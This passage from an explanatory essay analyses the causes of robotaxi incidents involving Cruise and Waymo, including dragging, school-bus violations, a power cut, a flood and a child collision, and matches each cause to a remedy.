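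After the impact, the car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a subsystem detected collisions and decided whether the car should pull over or stay where it was. It classified the collision as a side impact and therefore chose to pull over. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car began to move about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

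The published accounts describe one conclusion, "side impact", and do not show whether the planner received any probability that somebody was under the car. Even a small probability should have kept the car stopped, because dragging a person is much worse than blocking a lane while somebody checks.

Waiting would also have brought new information quickly. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and could see and hear what had happened. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again. The minimal-risk manoeuvre, meant to make the situation safer, caused the dragging.

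Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the crash fits ISO 21448's category of functional insufficiency better than that of a malfunction. The public version of Exponent's report is too heavily redacted to show whether Cruise had too few examples of people in contact with a car. Even the direction in which the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her is redacted.

Cruise's communication failures belong in a separate category, because a better estimate of uncertainty in the car would not have prevented them. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day, according to the law firm's findings that Cruise published. Cruise tried to show the officials the full video but did not tell them about the dragging.

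### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, attributes this to an existing rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles, combined with a 20 August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the planner sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

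On this account, perception had found the bus, and more pictures of school buses would not have helped. The fault was in how two parts of the design interacted. Waymo's engineers may not have foreseen the combination, but a test with a stopped bus could have exposed it. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

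Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the update. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta incidents happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation cannot account for them.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

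The software flagged its uncertainty, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's account does not explain why the software requested help in clear daylight, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The cause could be poor perception, a cautious rule that required confirmation, or both.

A planner can allow for wrong answers. Suppose that the software gives a 95% probability that the signals are active and that remote assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time (both figures are invented). After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

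$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 28\% .$$

The car should therefore stay stopped and request a second opinion.

The causes of the other violations have not been established. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The original diagnosis may have been wrong or incomplete, or the update may not have fully corrected the fault.

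### Dark signals, floodwater and a running child

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

These cars could already recognize a dark traffic light. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat such junctions as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and so many requests arrived at once that some responses were delayed.

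An assistant could easily resolve one car's uncertainty, but the power cut made many cars uncertain at once, and delays can start suddenly when requests exceed what the assistants can handle. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one dark signal in ten prompts a request and that the assistants can answer 120 requests an hour. If the fleet encounters 1,000 dark signals an hour, the assistants can keep up. If it encounters 2,000, the backlog grows by 80 requests an hour, and a car that asks for help at the end of the first hour waits 40 minutes.

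Waymo wrote that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The problem was therefore how the procedure scaled, and training a network on more images of dark signals would not have fixed it. Waymo instead decided to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, also notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats every car as independent.

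The flood recall of 2026 began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and continued. Perception had recognised the hazard and represented some doubt about it, so the main fault seems to be the planning rule. Slowing down to look longer may not have helped, because the water's depth may not be visible from the surface. It is unclear from the report whether the car estimated the depth.

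Waymo responded on the same day by restricting where and when its cars drive if higher-speed roads might flood. Its restriction on freeway driving was a similar temporary response. According to NHTSA, the cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, and a planned update would help them detect and avoid such zones. The car at the flood had already detected the water, so better detection alone would not have stopped it.

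Chance played a larger part in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. In a statement that Blad quotes, Waymo said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

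Nobody could have predicted exactly when the child would run out. But NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so the car could have allowed for hidden children. If it had braked equally hard from the same place at 16 mph, it would have stopped at about the point of contact, since $\sqrt{17^2-6^2} \approx 16$. A slightly lower speed could therefore have prevented the collision, even though the child's movement would have been just as unpredictable.

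The basic facts of this case have changed. NHTSA's opening document describes a double-parked SUV, but Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary NTSB findings that describe a child leaving the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction. Both investigations were still open when Land Line reported this, so any classification of the uncertainty behind the planner's choice of speed is provisional.

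### From cause to remedy

The last column of the table lists changes that sound relevant but would probably not have addressed the cause. These entries are judgements based on the public records.

| Cause | Event | Suitable remedy | Likely to miss the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Tempe | A new class of scenario | More drives along the same route |
| The car's body hid the pedestrian from its lidar | San Francisco, 2023 | A sensor with a view beside and under the car, or a rule to stay still | A lidar with a longer range |
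| A new prediction method triggered an old rule | School buses, autumn 2025 | A changed planning rule and a test of the combination | More images of buses |
| A wrong answer from a remote assistant | Austin, January 2026 | A second check before the car passes a bus | A change only to the rule about blocking buses |
| Too many requests at once | Power cut | Information shared across the fleet, or more assistants | Better recognition of dark signals |
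| The car continued into water of uncertain depth | Flooded road | A narrower design domain, then a rule to stop | Better detection of water |

More training data is not a main remedy in any row, partly because companies publish so little about their data. The best candidate for this remedy is Uber's changing classifications. If Uber had found few people pushing bicycles in its training set, collecting more examples would have been sensible. But Uber should still have kept each object's past positions when its class changed, because no classifier is right in every frame.

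Developers can narrow the design domain before they have a complete diagnosis, which is an advantage over the other remedies. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood and was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. Such a restriction reduces service, and it works only if the company can recognise the dangerous conditions in advance.

The results of a fix are also evidence about whether the diagnosis was correct. If a conflict between two rules caused all the school-bus violations, removing the conflict should have ended them. Developers should compare violations per bus encounter, because a weekly count would fall during the school holidays even if the software stayed the same.

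### Labelling with hindsight

Hindsight can make it seem obvious that developers should have listed the event that caused a crash. Suppose a team listed 2,000 hazards before release but had time to test only 200. If one of the other 1,800 later causes a crash, the team knew about the hazard but did not necessarily neglect it. To judge whether it did, an investigator needs to know how likely and severe the hazard seemed at the time, compared with the 200 that the team tested.

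Whether an event looks foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. "A hit-and-run driver throws a pedestrian in front of the car" sounds like a hazard nobody would list, but "a pedestrian in the next lane suddenly enters the car's lane" is an ordinary one that covers the same case. Koopman recounts that Cruise staff called tracking the pedestrian through this crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A company benefits from the narrow description because it makes the event look unforeseeable, while a critic can make almost any event look foreseeable by describing it broadly enough.

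Documents from before a failure are better evidence than either side's later account. The training with motorised dummies shows that Uber knew about jaywalkers before the Tempe crash. Waymo's school-bus record is less clear. Its monitoring identified a car that passed a bus on 22 September 2025, but Waymo only later recognised this as the first known case of the defect. According to the recall report, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing an increase in such events. An investigator who reads the final chronology could easily conclude that Waymo already understood the problem on 22 September.

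Investigators can also show a recording to engineers who do not know how it ends. They could stop the Cruise recording 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, with the Nissan approaching the pedestrian, and ask what might happen next. If most engineers wrote that the Nissan might hit her, the possibility was foreseeable from the scene. Others might write that she could notice the Nissan and run back across the robotaxi's lane, which is Koopman's example. Slowing down at that point would have prepared the robotaxi for both possibilities.
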